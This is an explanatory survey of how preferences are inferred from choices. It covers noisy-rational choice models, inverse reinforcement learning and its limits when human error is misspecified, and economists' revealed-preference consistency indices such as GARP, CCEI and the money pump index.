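This matters when comparing people. If two people want cake equally strongly but one is more distracted, an analyst who sets β to 1 for both will conclude that the distracted person cares less about cake. Comparisons within one person's choices are safer, because β cancels out. Suppose taking a dollar off the price of a dessert raises the log of its odds by 0.5. The dieter's preference for cake is then worth 1.39/0.5, or about $2.77, whatever β is.

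Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, points out that the choices of a perfect maximiser reveal only the order of the utilities. Random errors let the analyst measure the gaps between utilities as well, because people make more mistakes when options are close in value.

These measurements depend on the assumed shape of the errors. Suppose someone chooses A over B 80 per cent of the time and A over C 99 per cent of the time. The gap between A and C is then 3.3 times the gap between A and B if the errors are Gumbel, but 2.8 times if they are normal.

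### Options that are nearly copies

Luce's assumption about odds fails when some options closely resemble each other, as the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. In McFadden's version of the counterexample, people are equally likely to choose a pony or a bicycle. Someone then offers a second bicycle that differs only in colour. We would expect people to still choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time, but the noisily rational formula gives each option a probability of one third.

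Transport economists make the same point with a car and a red bus. The University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) explains that every new bus colour lowers the predicted share of car travel. If people like the car and the bus equally, the model predicts that painting buses in nine colours would cut car travel from half of all trips to a tenth.

The mistake is to assume that the errors on different options are independent. Someone who feels like cycling today will be keener on both bicycles. Replacing Gumbel errors with independent normal ones does not help. McFadden shows that the problem affects any formula based only on each option's average utility and not on how similar the options are.

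It also affects inferences about preferences. Suppose the dieter likes cake and fruit equally and has cake, apples, pears and plums in the house. She eats cake half the time and each fruit a sixth of the time. Because she eats cake three times as often as any particular fruit, the analyst concludes that she prefers it by log 3, or about 1.1, at β = 1.

Economists often fix this by grouping similar options. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire treats the two buses as a single option worth one bus plus a bonus of (log 2)/μ for the choice of colour, where μ is the rationality coefficient for choosing between the buses. If people see the buses as interchangeable apart from colour, they hardly ever have a strong reason to pick one over the other, so μ is very large and the bonus almost disappears. The car's share of trips then stays at half. This works well if the analyst knows which options belong together.

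Grouping is harder for robots that learn from people's movements, because possible movements vary continuously and some have many more near-copies than others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing each route's weight by its total similarity to all the available routes:

P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route) / (total similarity to all routes)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Three nearly identical routes each have their weight divided by about three, so together they count as one option.

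Bobu and colleagues tested this with 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between two equally short routes around an obstacle, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group had two extra routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the noisily rational model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, while the new model predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the noisily rational prediction but not from the new model's. The second group had only 37 people, though, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three routes on the right.

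The researchers then simulated routes with each model and used both models to infer the rewards behind them. Each model did better on the routes it had generated, so the new model improves inference only to the extent that people choose the way it assumes. The researchers also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. In two of the three tasks, the new model's inferences from one person's demonstration varied less with the sample of alternative movements used for comparison. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the noisily rational model's inferences were more stable. Neither robot-arm result shows which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

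### Choices with later consequences

Many choices affect later ones, so a person may consider more than the immediate reward. The Q-value of an action a in state s adds the two together:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount factor. A noisily rational person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)).

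The value of the next state depends on how the person expects to choose when they get there. Suppose the dieter is shopping for tomorrow and can buy either cake alone or both cake and fruit. Cake is worth 1 and fruit 0, β is 1, and we ignore one day's discounting. If she expects to choose perfectly tomorrow, both baskets are worth 1, so she has no reason to favour either.

Cundy and Filan also describe a version in which people allow for their own future errors. If she expects to slip as often tomorrow as she does today, having both desserts is worth only 0.73, so she leans towards buying cake alone. In the economists' version, she expects to have good reasons for eating fruit on some evenings, so having both is worth 1.31 and she leans towards buying both. An analyst will draw different conclusions from what she buys depending on which version they assume.

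Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, uses the version in which people expect to choose perfectly later. The analyst first decides how plausible each possible reward function is. To score a function, a program computes its Q-values, multiplies the resulting probabilities of all the actions the person took, and multiplies that product by the function's initial plausibility.

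There are usually too many reward functions to score them all. A toy problem in Cundy and Filan's paper, with a taxi on a five-by-five grid, has about 6.7 million. The program instead moves from one reward function to another, favouring those with higher scores. The share of time it spends on each function approximates its probability.

Economists had already extended McFadden's model to sequences of choices in the 1980s. In their version, the value of a state is

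V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

where the sum covers every action available in that state. This is the calculation that gave 1.31 for the dieter. It assumes that a person's unseen reasons simply add to the rewards, follow a Gumbel distribution and are drawn afresh at every step.

In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues reached the same equations by maximising entropy. Rawat and Rust call the two models nearly isomorphic, meaning that their mathematical structure is almost identical. Fitting either model means adjusting the weight on each feature until the model's predicted total matches the total in the data. In the café example, the fitted model predicts 10 spoonfuls of sugar a week.

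The 2008 method counted randomness in the world as well as in the person's choices, a flaw the 2010 method corrected. Suppose two routes are equally good, but one leads by chance to either of two equally good car parks. Maximising the entropy of whole trips makes that route twice as likely as the other, even though the driver can't control which car park it leads to. Counting only the randomness in the driver's own decisions makes the two routes equally likely.

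Even the maximum-entropy method has the problem of near-copies. Suppose a driver can go left along one road, or go right and then take either of two roads, and all three routes are equally good. Bayesian IRL predicts that the driver will go left half the time, because the two turns have equal Q-values. The maximum-entropy method gives each complete route a probability of one third, so it predicts that the driver will go right two times in three.

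Rawat and Rust criticise Bayesian IRL for favouring paths with fewer branches. Bobu and colleagues think it is a mistake to give each of several similar routes an equal share of the probability. Which prediction is better depends on whether drivers see the two roads on the right as different routes or as versions of the same one.

Sequences also make it harder to recover rewards. An analyst can infer only differences between Q-values from the choices, and a Q-value combines the immediate reward with later rewards. The dieter may eat fruit because she enjoys it or because she wants to weigh less next month. Rawat and Rust show that an analyst can always fit behaviour perfectly by setting each action's reward equal to the log of its probability. If β = 1 and the dieter eats cake on 80 per cent of evenings, the rewards are −0.22 for cake and −1.61 for fruit. These rewards reproduce her choice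 probabilities exactly, even if she eats fruit only because she is concerned about her weight.

The usual solution is to fix the reward of one action in every state and measure the others against it. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, which set the reward for stopping to zero. They warn that such an assumption is risky because a wrong one can still fit the data perfectly.

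The error would show only when the consequences of the actions changed. Suppose a new drug prevents cake from affecting the dieter's weight. The rewards of −0.22 and −1.61 imply that she will still eat fruit one evening in five. But if she ate it only to control her weight, she will eat it less often. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, if the rest of the model is correct.

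## Theory: when behaviour cannot separate preferences from mistakes

The proof that two environments can determine a person's rewards assumes an error model. Christiano asks what an analyst could infer without one. In what he calls the easy goal inference problem, the analyst has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The analyst must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thinks this problem is wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

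The table already predicts the person perfectly, so better predictions can't help. A machine meant to outperform the person still needs an error model to determine which habits to keep. Suppose an expert driver always brakes early before a bend. If the error model treats this as excessive caution, the machine will brake later. If the model treats it as a taste for smooth rides, the machine will brake early too. Both models predict the same braking, so engineers can't choose between them with the usual test of which predicts better.

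Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks in which people are nearly rational, such as driving, but he doubts that these models would work for designing a city or running a company. In his view, people are not rational agents plus some noise, and describing their imperfections is probably no easier than describing all of their behaviour.

### One policy, three explanations

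Armstrong and Mindermann formalised this worry. Their analyst also knows a person's whole policy π and looks for a planner p and a reward function R with p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies this equation. Their one-line proof takes the planner to be the rule "follow π, whatever the rewards are".

Suppose the dieter eats cake every evening. At least three explanations fit.

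| Her planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Keeping cake in the house |
| Chooses the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Replacing the cake with fruit |
| Eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Nothing makes any difference |

The trick in the second row works for any planner, including one with realistic biases. Write −p for the planner that does whatever p would do if all the rewards changed sign, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

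−p(−R) = p(R) = π

So if a biased planner and a reward function R explain someone's behaviour, the reversed planner and −R explain it equally well.

The same thing happens with noisy choices. If the dieter eats cake on 80 per cent of evenings, β times the utility gap is 1.39. This could mean that β is 1 and cake is worth 1.39 more to her, or that β is −1 and fruit is worth 1.39 more. Analysts avoid the second answer by assuming, without evidence from her choices, that β is never negative.

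A helper who makes no such assumption can guarantee little. Suppose the helper knows only that each dessert is worth between −1 and 1 to the dieter. If it always serves the same dessert, she could lose 2 an evening compared with having the other one. Tossing a coin limits her worst average loss to 1, and no other rule has a lower limit. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2017, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes the policy's loss at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

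### Why more environments and simpler explanations don't help

Observing a person in more environments can settle some questions about their rewards, but it can't distinguish a planner and reward from the pair with both reversed, because they produce the same behaviour in every environment. We could offer the dieter yoghurt, hide the cake, or give her a drug that stops cake from affecting her weight, and she would respond the same way whether she was maximising R or minimising −R. Asking her what she wants doesn't settle it either, because her answer is another action that the policy already includes.

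Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. The argument has two steps:

1. Any explanation that fits the policy also contains it, because running the planner on the reward function gives π. A program for the simplest explanation therefore needs only a few extra lines to become a program for π.
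2. A program for π needs only a few extra lines to become one of the explanations in the table. For example, the lines might say "ignore the rewards, follow π, and set every reward to zero".

The explanation with zero rewards is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation, and so is the one that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Changing the sign of both the planner and the rewards takes only two minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer any reward function to its opposite.

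Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person is much more complicated than these trivial ones. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The policy records what each person would pay after seeing each number. A sensible account must also include what each person would have paid without the bias and the reason the bias is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

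People disagree about how to explain behaviour and what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and others in which people changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument. So a sensible account of someone's preferences and mistakes would contain many details that the policy leaves open. This part of their case is a conjecture, because nobody has written down a sensible account whose length we could measure. The result about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

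There are several ways to try to make simplicity favour the right answer, but each has a problem. One is to choose a programming language in which the right answer is very short, but somebody would have to know the right answer to choose that language. Another is to penalise slow programs as well as long ones, but this doesn't help because a planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than the policy itself. A third is to require the planner and the rewards to be about equally complicated. This would exclude the three explanations in the table, but an analyst could get around this by combining them, for instance by using zero rewards in some situations and a reward for whatever the person does in others.

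### What an analyst has to assume

One reply is to restrict the set of planners, as the noisily rational model does by assuming that people choose better options more often. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption is too strong, because it leaves no room for systematic bias, and that simplicity alone is too weak. They hope something in between will work. Researchers who try to learn the planner from data also need such a starting point, for example a planner that is close to rational.

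Another reply is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One example is that nobody wants to lose their keys. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes.

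Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the need for such assumptions with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he is playing very confidently. Alice can fold or call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands. She calls. She may want to win money and trust the odds. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. These two goals have exactly opposite rewards, and in both cases she acts sensibly given what she believes.

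If Alice were a computer program, we might read her code. She seems to want money if the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half. She seems to be pursuing Bob if it estimates the chance from his manner and calls when it is below half. But this works only if we know what each part of the program represents, and nobody can label the parts of a human brain that way. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls with the better hand, we would conclude that she wants money, but only because we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

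Advertising raises the same problem. Suppose a program shows someone a manipulative advert and the person buys the product. The person may now want the product, or their preferences may be unchanged and the advert may have interfered with how they act on them. Both explanations fit the purchase, and a program that models only the first will infer that its adverts help people get what they want.

### Models that are nearly right

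In practice, analysts assume something like noisy rationality and accept that it is only roughly right. That would be good enough if a small error in the model of human behaviour always led to a small error in the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about how these errors are related.

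They measure the error in a model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person. To calculate this, they divide the person's probability of making each choice by the model's, take the log, and average the results, weighted by how often the person makes each choice. The divergence is 0 if the model is exactly right, and about 0.46 if someone eats cake 73 per cent of the time and the model predicts 27 per cent. They measure the error in the inferred rewards by their squared distance from the true ones.

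The discouraging theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range. For any model and any set of observed choices, there could be a person who differs from the model by as little as we like, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible. This holds even if every observed choice was the person's most probable one.

Suppose the dieter can cut a slice of cake of any weight, and she cuts one of 137.2 grams. An analyst using a standard model concludes that she likes big slices. But she might prefer small slices and be drawn by a quirk to exactly 137.2 grams. If the quirk covers a range only a ten-thousandth of a gram wide, it can make that weight thousands of times as likely as any other while accounting for just 1 per cent of her choices. The model is then almost right about her overall, but completely wrong about the one slice the analyst saw. Hong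 and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the observed choices.

The encouraging theorem sets a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The condition is that the log of a choice's probability, plotted against the reward, always curves downwards at a rate of at least c. Roughly, once a change in the reward has made an action less attractive, more change in the same direction can't make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues consider this condition natural, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

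Suppose fruit is worth 1 more to the dieter than cake, seeing cake adds 0.1 to its pull, and β is 1. The analyst ignores this added pull but knows that the true gap in worth is at most 2 in either direction. With plenty of data, the analyst will conclude that fruit is worth 0.9 more. The squared error is 0.01, and the theorem's limit is about 0.02. If seeing cake adds 2 instead, the analyst will conclude that cake is worth 1 more. The squared error is then 4 and the limit is about 52, even though the squared error can't exceed 16 when the true and inferred gaps are both in this range. The limit is therefore useful for slight temptation but not for strong temptation.

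Hong and colleagues also give upper limits on the divergence for two particular biases. If someone is more short-sighted than the model assumes, the limit is proportional to the difference between the assumed and true discount factors, but the multiplier can be very large. With two actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.95 and a true one of 0.9, the limit is 40.

Their experiments are more encouraging than these numbers. In three small gridworlds (mazes of squares), a simulated agent could walk to a goal or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and had to avoid lava. The analyst had to infer how much the goal was worth. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. Some agents underestimated this chance, and others were short-sighted. In all three mazes, a small divergence led to a small error in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally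 with the divergence.

The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The analyst had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others were still learning the game.

The researchers then collected games from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong position for the pad. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into the analyst's model, the inferred position steadily improved.

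These tests are easier than most real problems. The analyst had to infer only one number and knew everything else about the reward. In the test with human players, the researchers improved the model by mixing in the program that had generated the behaviour, but someone improving a model of real people doesn't know which changes make it more accurate.

### Which errors the common models tolerate

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function, not just those with one unknown number. Their first paper on the subject, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumes unlimited data and uses two standards of success. The lower standard requires the inferred rewards to lead to the same optimal policies as the true ones. The higher standard requires them to rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order as the true rewards do.

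A model that assumes perfect choices meets neither standard under any misspecification. The noisily rational model meets the lower standard for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. The errors don't have to follow the Gumbel distribution or any other particular distribution. If the dieter likes cake best, then yoghurt, then fruit, and eats them on 60, 10 and 30 per cent of occasions, the analyst will correctly conclude that cake is her favourite but wrongly conclude that she prefers fruit to yoghurt. The model still meets the higher standard if the analyst is wrong about β, but not if the analyst is wrong about anything else. The maximum-entropy model tolerates errors in its own noise setting. Overall, it tolerates more misspecification than the perfect-choice model and less than the noisily rational one.

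Neither guarantee covers a dieter who usually gives in to temptation.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the lower standard. Suppose an analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and has a reward function that fits the behaviour. Adding 9 for entering a certain room and −10 for leaving it one step later gives a new function that fits just as well, because the −10 is discounted to −9 and the two changes cancel. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.8, the −10 is worth only −8, and the new function makes visiting the room seem worth 1 more than it is. With 900 and −1,000, the visit seems worth 100 more, and the analyst can't rule out any of these functions from the behaviour.

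An analyst's mistakes about the outcomes of actions cause a similar problem. If the analyst thinks that a gamble has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 10 and 0 fit a person's behaviour as well as rewards of 0 and 10, because both average 5. If the first outcome actually has a 90 per cent chance, the gamble is worth 9 under the first pair of rewards and 1 under the second.

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that small errors about discounting did little harm. The results differ mostly because of what the analyst already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best. In their gridworlds the analyst knows where the rewards are, so the analyst cannot add 9 in one place and subtract 10 in another. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. They also require the optimal policies to match exactly, and acknowledge that a nearly correct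 discount factor would presumably give similar policies.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replaced this all-or-nothing test with a measure of distance. They object to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues used. If cake is worth 1 and fruit 0, multiplying both by 100 gives a large squared distance from the original rewards without changing any decision. If cake is worth 0.01 and fruit 0, swapping the two values gives a tiny squared distance but reverses the decision.

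Their own measure first removes differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, such as rewards for entering and leaving a room that cancel out. It then rescales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate used this measure to work out how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the rewards exceeds a chosen limit. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This limits what an analyst can guarantee, but typical errors may be much smaller, as they were in the gridworlds.

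### Missing information and unseen plans

A model can also fail because the analyst is wrong about the person's situation. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. An analyst who assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that the person likes walking. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. An analyst who watches someone repeatedly forget and reset passwords might conclude that the person likes resetting them.

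Analysts can also be wrong about what someone is able to do. If the shop had sold out of fruit, analysts can't tell from the dieter's cake which she prefers. Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who hits back by reflex when somebody attacks him. Programming software to label the punch as an ordinary action requires an assumption about whether it reflects his values.

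They also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and she does it on the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the analyst must infer how much she values finishing. Finishing early is slightly better, so a rational person would either start on the first day or never start.

An analyst who assumes rational choice with random errors becomes very confident after six days that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the analyst decides that her choices were mostly noise, so after nine days of observation the estimate of how much she cares is roughly back where it started. Another analyst, who allows that Alice may discount hyperbolically, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

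Long-term plans make it harder to judge a model of someone's preferences by how accurately it predicts their behaviour. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but two small mistakes about the details would drop it to 98. The more accurate model would then be the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

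One might object that the details of a person's work would reveal their goal. A student preparing for an exam reads differently from one reading for pleasure, so a model that captured this difference would make better predictions. Steinhardt and Evans think this argument is reasonable but not certain. They point out that linguists expected models built on sentence structure to predict the next word best, but simpler models that ignored this structure did better.

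The available records make this problem worse, because many of them follow many people, each only briefly. Longer records often cover only what people do online, so they may show a student reading Wikipedia every night but not the exam or the job that followed.

### Learning from several imperfect people

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that somebody can say how large people's mistakes are, but don't specify how people make them. For each person who demonstrates a task, the analyst states a limit on how far that person's average reward falls short of the best possible, then keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits.

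Suppose we scale the rewards for cake and fruit so that they add up to 1. The dieter eats cake on 80 per cent of evenings, and we assume that her average reward is at most 0.1 below the best possible. Cake must then be worth between 0.44 and 0.75. If it were worth more, her fruit evenings would put her more than 0.1 below the best, and if it were worth less, her cake evenings would. Now suppose somebody with the same tastes eats fruit every evening and is also at most 0.1 below the best. This lowers the upper end of the range to 0.55. As long as these limits on the shortfall are correct, adding people with the same tastes never widens the range or excludes the true value.

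Kim and colleagues prove that this method can find the right rewards even if nobody performs the task well, provided that every seriously wrong reward function would break at least one person's limit. The limits must be close to people's actual shortfalls, because very generous limits rule out few reward functions.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which were useful shortcuts. In one version, each simulated demonstrator knew about a single portal and ignored the rest. To evaluate the inferred rewards, the researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under those rewards, with 0 being perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With the maximum-entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever people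 do often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut.

They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems, using five simulated demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools, such as addition or division. On average, the new method preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy and the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

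Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to this method. A reward function that assigns everything the same value satisfies every limit, because nobody can fall short when nothing is better than anything else. To avoid it, Kim and colleagues assume that some baseline behaviour is worse than the demonstrators' and pick the function that gives the demonstrators the biggest advantage over it. Both this assumption and the declared limits are normative assumptions, since neither comes from the behaviour itself.

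The limits are also hardest to set when people share a systematic bias. Suppose the dieter values fruit at 0.8 and cake at 0.2, but eats cake on 80 per cent of evenings because she gives in to temptation. Her average is 0.48 below the best possible, so a limit of 0.1 on this shortfall excludes her true preferences. A limit of 0.5 includes them, but it also allows cake to be worth anything from 0.19 to 1. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the results perform, which requires some other way of telling good results from bad ones.

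## Spending data: scoring how consistent people are

Kim and colleagues have to assume in advance how large people's mistakes can be. Economists who study spending records first ask whether any utility function could have produced the purchases, which requires no such limit. If none could, they measure how far the purchases are from consistency. They still have to assume that people buy what they like rather than what they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no record of behaviour can establish this.

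### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose good X costs 2 and good Y costs 1, and a shopper spends 100 on 40 of X and 20 of Y, written (40, 20). The next month the prices swap, and the shopper spends 100 on (20, 40).

In the first month, (20, 40) would have cost only 80, so the shopper apparently prefers (40, 20). In the second month, (40, 20) would have cost only 80, so the shopper apparently prefers (20, 40), which contradicts the first month's choice.

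Preferences revealed in this way can form chains. If purchases rank A above B and B above C, they also rank A above C. GARP requires that if any such chain ranks A at least as high as B, the person never buys B when A would have cost less.

If baskets A and B cost the same, someone who likes them equally could buy either. But if A costs less, a person who buys B could have bought A and spent the change on a little more of something. Anyone who always wants more would prefer that to A alone, so buying B means they strictly prefer B to A.

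Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function explains all of them. His theorem also gives a way to find such a function. For each purchase k, the analyst looks for a utility level Uₖ and a positive number λₖ, which is roughly what an extra unit of money was worth at the time. These numbers must satisfy the following condition for every pair of purchases:

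Uⱼ ≤ Uₖ + λₖ × (cost of basket j at the prices for purchase k − amount spent on purchase k)

For our shopper, the conditions are U₂ ≤ U₁ − 20λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 20λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no utility function explains both purchases.

Now suppose the shopper had bought (20, 60) in the first month and (60, 20) in the second. Each basket cost 100 when the shopper bought it and would have cost 140 in the other month, so there is no contradiction. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the conditions, and leads to this utility function for x units of X and y units of Y:

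U(x, y) = the smaller of 2x + y − 100 and x + 2y − 100

Many other functions explain these purchases equally well. Even perfectly consistent spending only narrows down what a person's preferences could be.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

Most households fail GARP if researchers watch them for long enough. In a much-studied set of records covering two years of grocery shopping by 494 American households, 396 households contradict themselves at least once. Because a single contradiction is enough to fail, economists have invented several indices to measure how badly people fail.

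To compute the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1972, the analyst shrinks every budget by the same factor e and infers a preference for A over B only if B would have cost at most e times what the person spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which all contradictions disappear. Our shopper's CCEI is 0.8. At that level we count only baskets that cost up to 80, and each basket costs exactly 80 when the shopper buys the other, so we can treat the two as equally good. This could mean that the shopper wasted up to 20 per cent of the money, or that the shopper can't tell apart baskets whose values differ by less than that.

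Hal Varian's 1990 version lets each budget shrink by a different amount. Shrinking one of our shopper's budgets to just under 80 is enough to remove the contradiction, so the average factor is 0.9.

The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other. Here it is 0.5, because the two purchases conflict and dropping either one removes the conflict.

The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the contradiction. The trader buys (20, 40) for 80 in the first month and (40, 20) for 80 in the second, then sells the shopper the basket they want each month for 100. The profit is 40 on spending of 200, so the index is 0.2. When someone's purchases contain several contradictions, researchers usually average the index across them. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example with three purchases that contain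 three cycles of contradictory choices. A trader could earn 25, 12.5 and 20 per cent of the spending involved in these cycles, or about 19 per cent on average.

Computing that average exactly is impractical for longer records, because 25 purchases can form more than a trillion cycles of length ten alone. Researchers often count only cycles of up to four purchases for this reason. Kader instead estimates the average from a random sample of cycles, and finds that the short-cycle figures for the American households were close to that estimate.

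To calculate Mark Dean and Daniel Martin's minimum cost index (2016), an analyst finds the lowest-cost set of revealed preferences that can be ignored to remove every contradiction, then divides its cost by total spending. Ignoring either of our shopper's revealed preferences costs 20, the difference between 100 and 80, so the index is 20/200, or 0.1.

Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester introduced the swaps index in 2015. For each possible ranking of the options, the analyst counts how many available options rank above the one the person chose, then averages that count across all the person's choices. The index is the lowest average that any ranking gives, and calculating it doesn't require prices. The dieter who ate cake on eight evenings and fruit on two has a swaps index of 0.2, because if cake ranks first, the dieter passed up one higher-ranked option on two of the ten evenings. Spending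 choices involve infinitely many baskets, so the analyst has to measure the size of the set of higher-ranked baskets instead of counting them.

These indices can disagree about who is less consistent. Suppose our shopper makes eight more purchases of 100 each, with no further contradictions. A second shopper also makes ten purchases of 100, but these form five contradictory pairs. In each pair, each basket would have cost 95 when the shopper bought the other.

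| Index | First shopper | Second shopper | Less consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.95 | First |
| Money pump | 0.20 | 0.05 | First |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.90 | 0.50 | Second |
| Minimum cost | 0.020 | 0.025 | Second |

The first shopper made one expensive mistake and the second made several cheap ones. The CCEI depends on the contradiction that is hardest to remove, and the money pump index depends on the average size of contradictions. The Houtman–Maks index is based on how many purchases must be removed to make the rest consistent, regardless of the size of the contradictions, while the minimum cost index depends on both number and size. Under the swaps index, a mistake is worse if the person passed over more options they like better, however little money was at stake.

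Real people rarely differ so neatly, so the choice of index usually matters less. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, calculated four of these indices for 1,055 people and found an average correlation of 0.81 between them.

### Could the test have caught anyone?

A high consistency score is meaningless if nobody could have got a low one. If a shopper's income rises every month while prices stay the same, each month's budget includes everything they could afford before. Their choices can't contradict each other, however carelessly they shop.

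In 1987 Stephen Bronars suggested using Becker's random households to check for this. The analyst gives simulated shoppers the same budgets as the real one and lets them choose at random. The share who violate GARP is the power of the test. With our shopper's two budgets, a random chooser has a one in three chance each month of picking a basket that would also have been affordable in the other month. A contradiction requires this to happen in both months, so the power is only one in nine, and passing the test is poor evidence that someone has stable preferences.

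The power rises quickly with the number of overlapping budgets. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman gave 25 budgets to each of 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel. A random chooser facing those budgets would almost certainly violate GARP.

Each participant divided points between two accounts, and a computer then picked one account with equal probability and paid out only the points in it. Points in one account usually cost more than points in the other. At prices of 2 and 1, for example, someone with 100 to spend could buy equal amounts and be guaranteed 33 points, or put everything into the cheaper account for an even chance of 100 points or nothing.

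The average CCEI was 0.88. Choi and colleagues also found that people with higher scores tended to be wealthier, and later researchers have linked such scores to income, education and expensive borrowing. Many economists therefore use consistency as a measure of how good someone's decisions are. The experiment has an advantage over bank records because everyone faces known options and odds. The correlation with wealth doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poor, since something else could affect both.

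### The same people in the supermarket

If consistency is a general ability, people who are consistent in an experiment should also be consistent when they shop. Chen and colleagues tested this with customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They had records of what 1,055 frequent shoppers spent on meat and vegetables in each of 24 months and invited the same people to divide money between two accounts in 22 rounds.

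The average CCEI was almost the same in both settings, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But the correlation between people's two scores was close to zero on all four indices, so someone's consistency in the experiment didn't help predict their consistency in the supermarket.

The researchers then gave 302 other customers three experimental tasks. Consistency scores for dividing money between risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger and at 0.31 with scores for choosing between ham and tomatoes. The food task resembled shopping more than the other two, but people completed all three tasks on similar screens. Chen and colleagues suspect that shared rules of thumb explain part of the agreement. For example, people who chose options near the middle in the risk task were more than twice as likely as others to do so in the sharing task.

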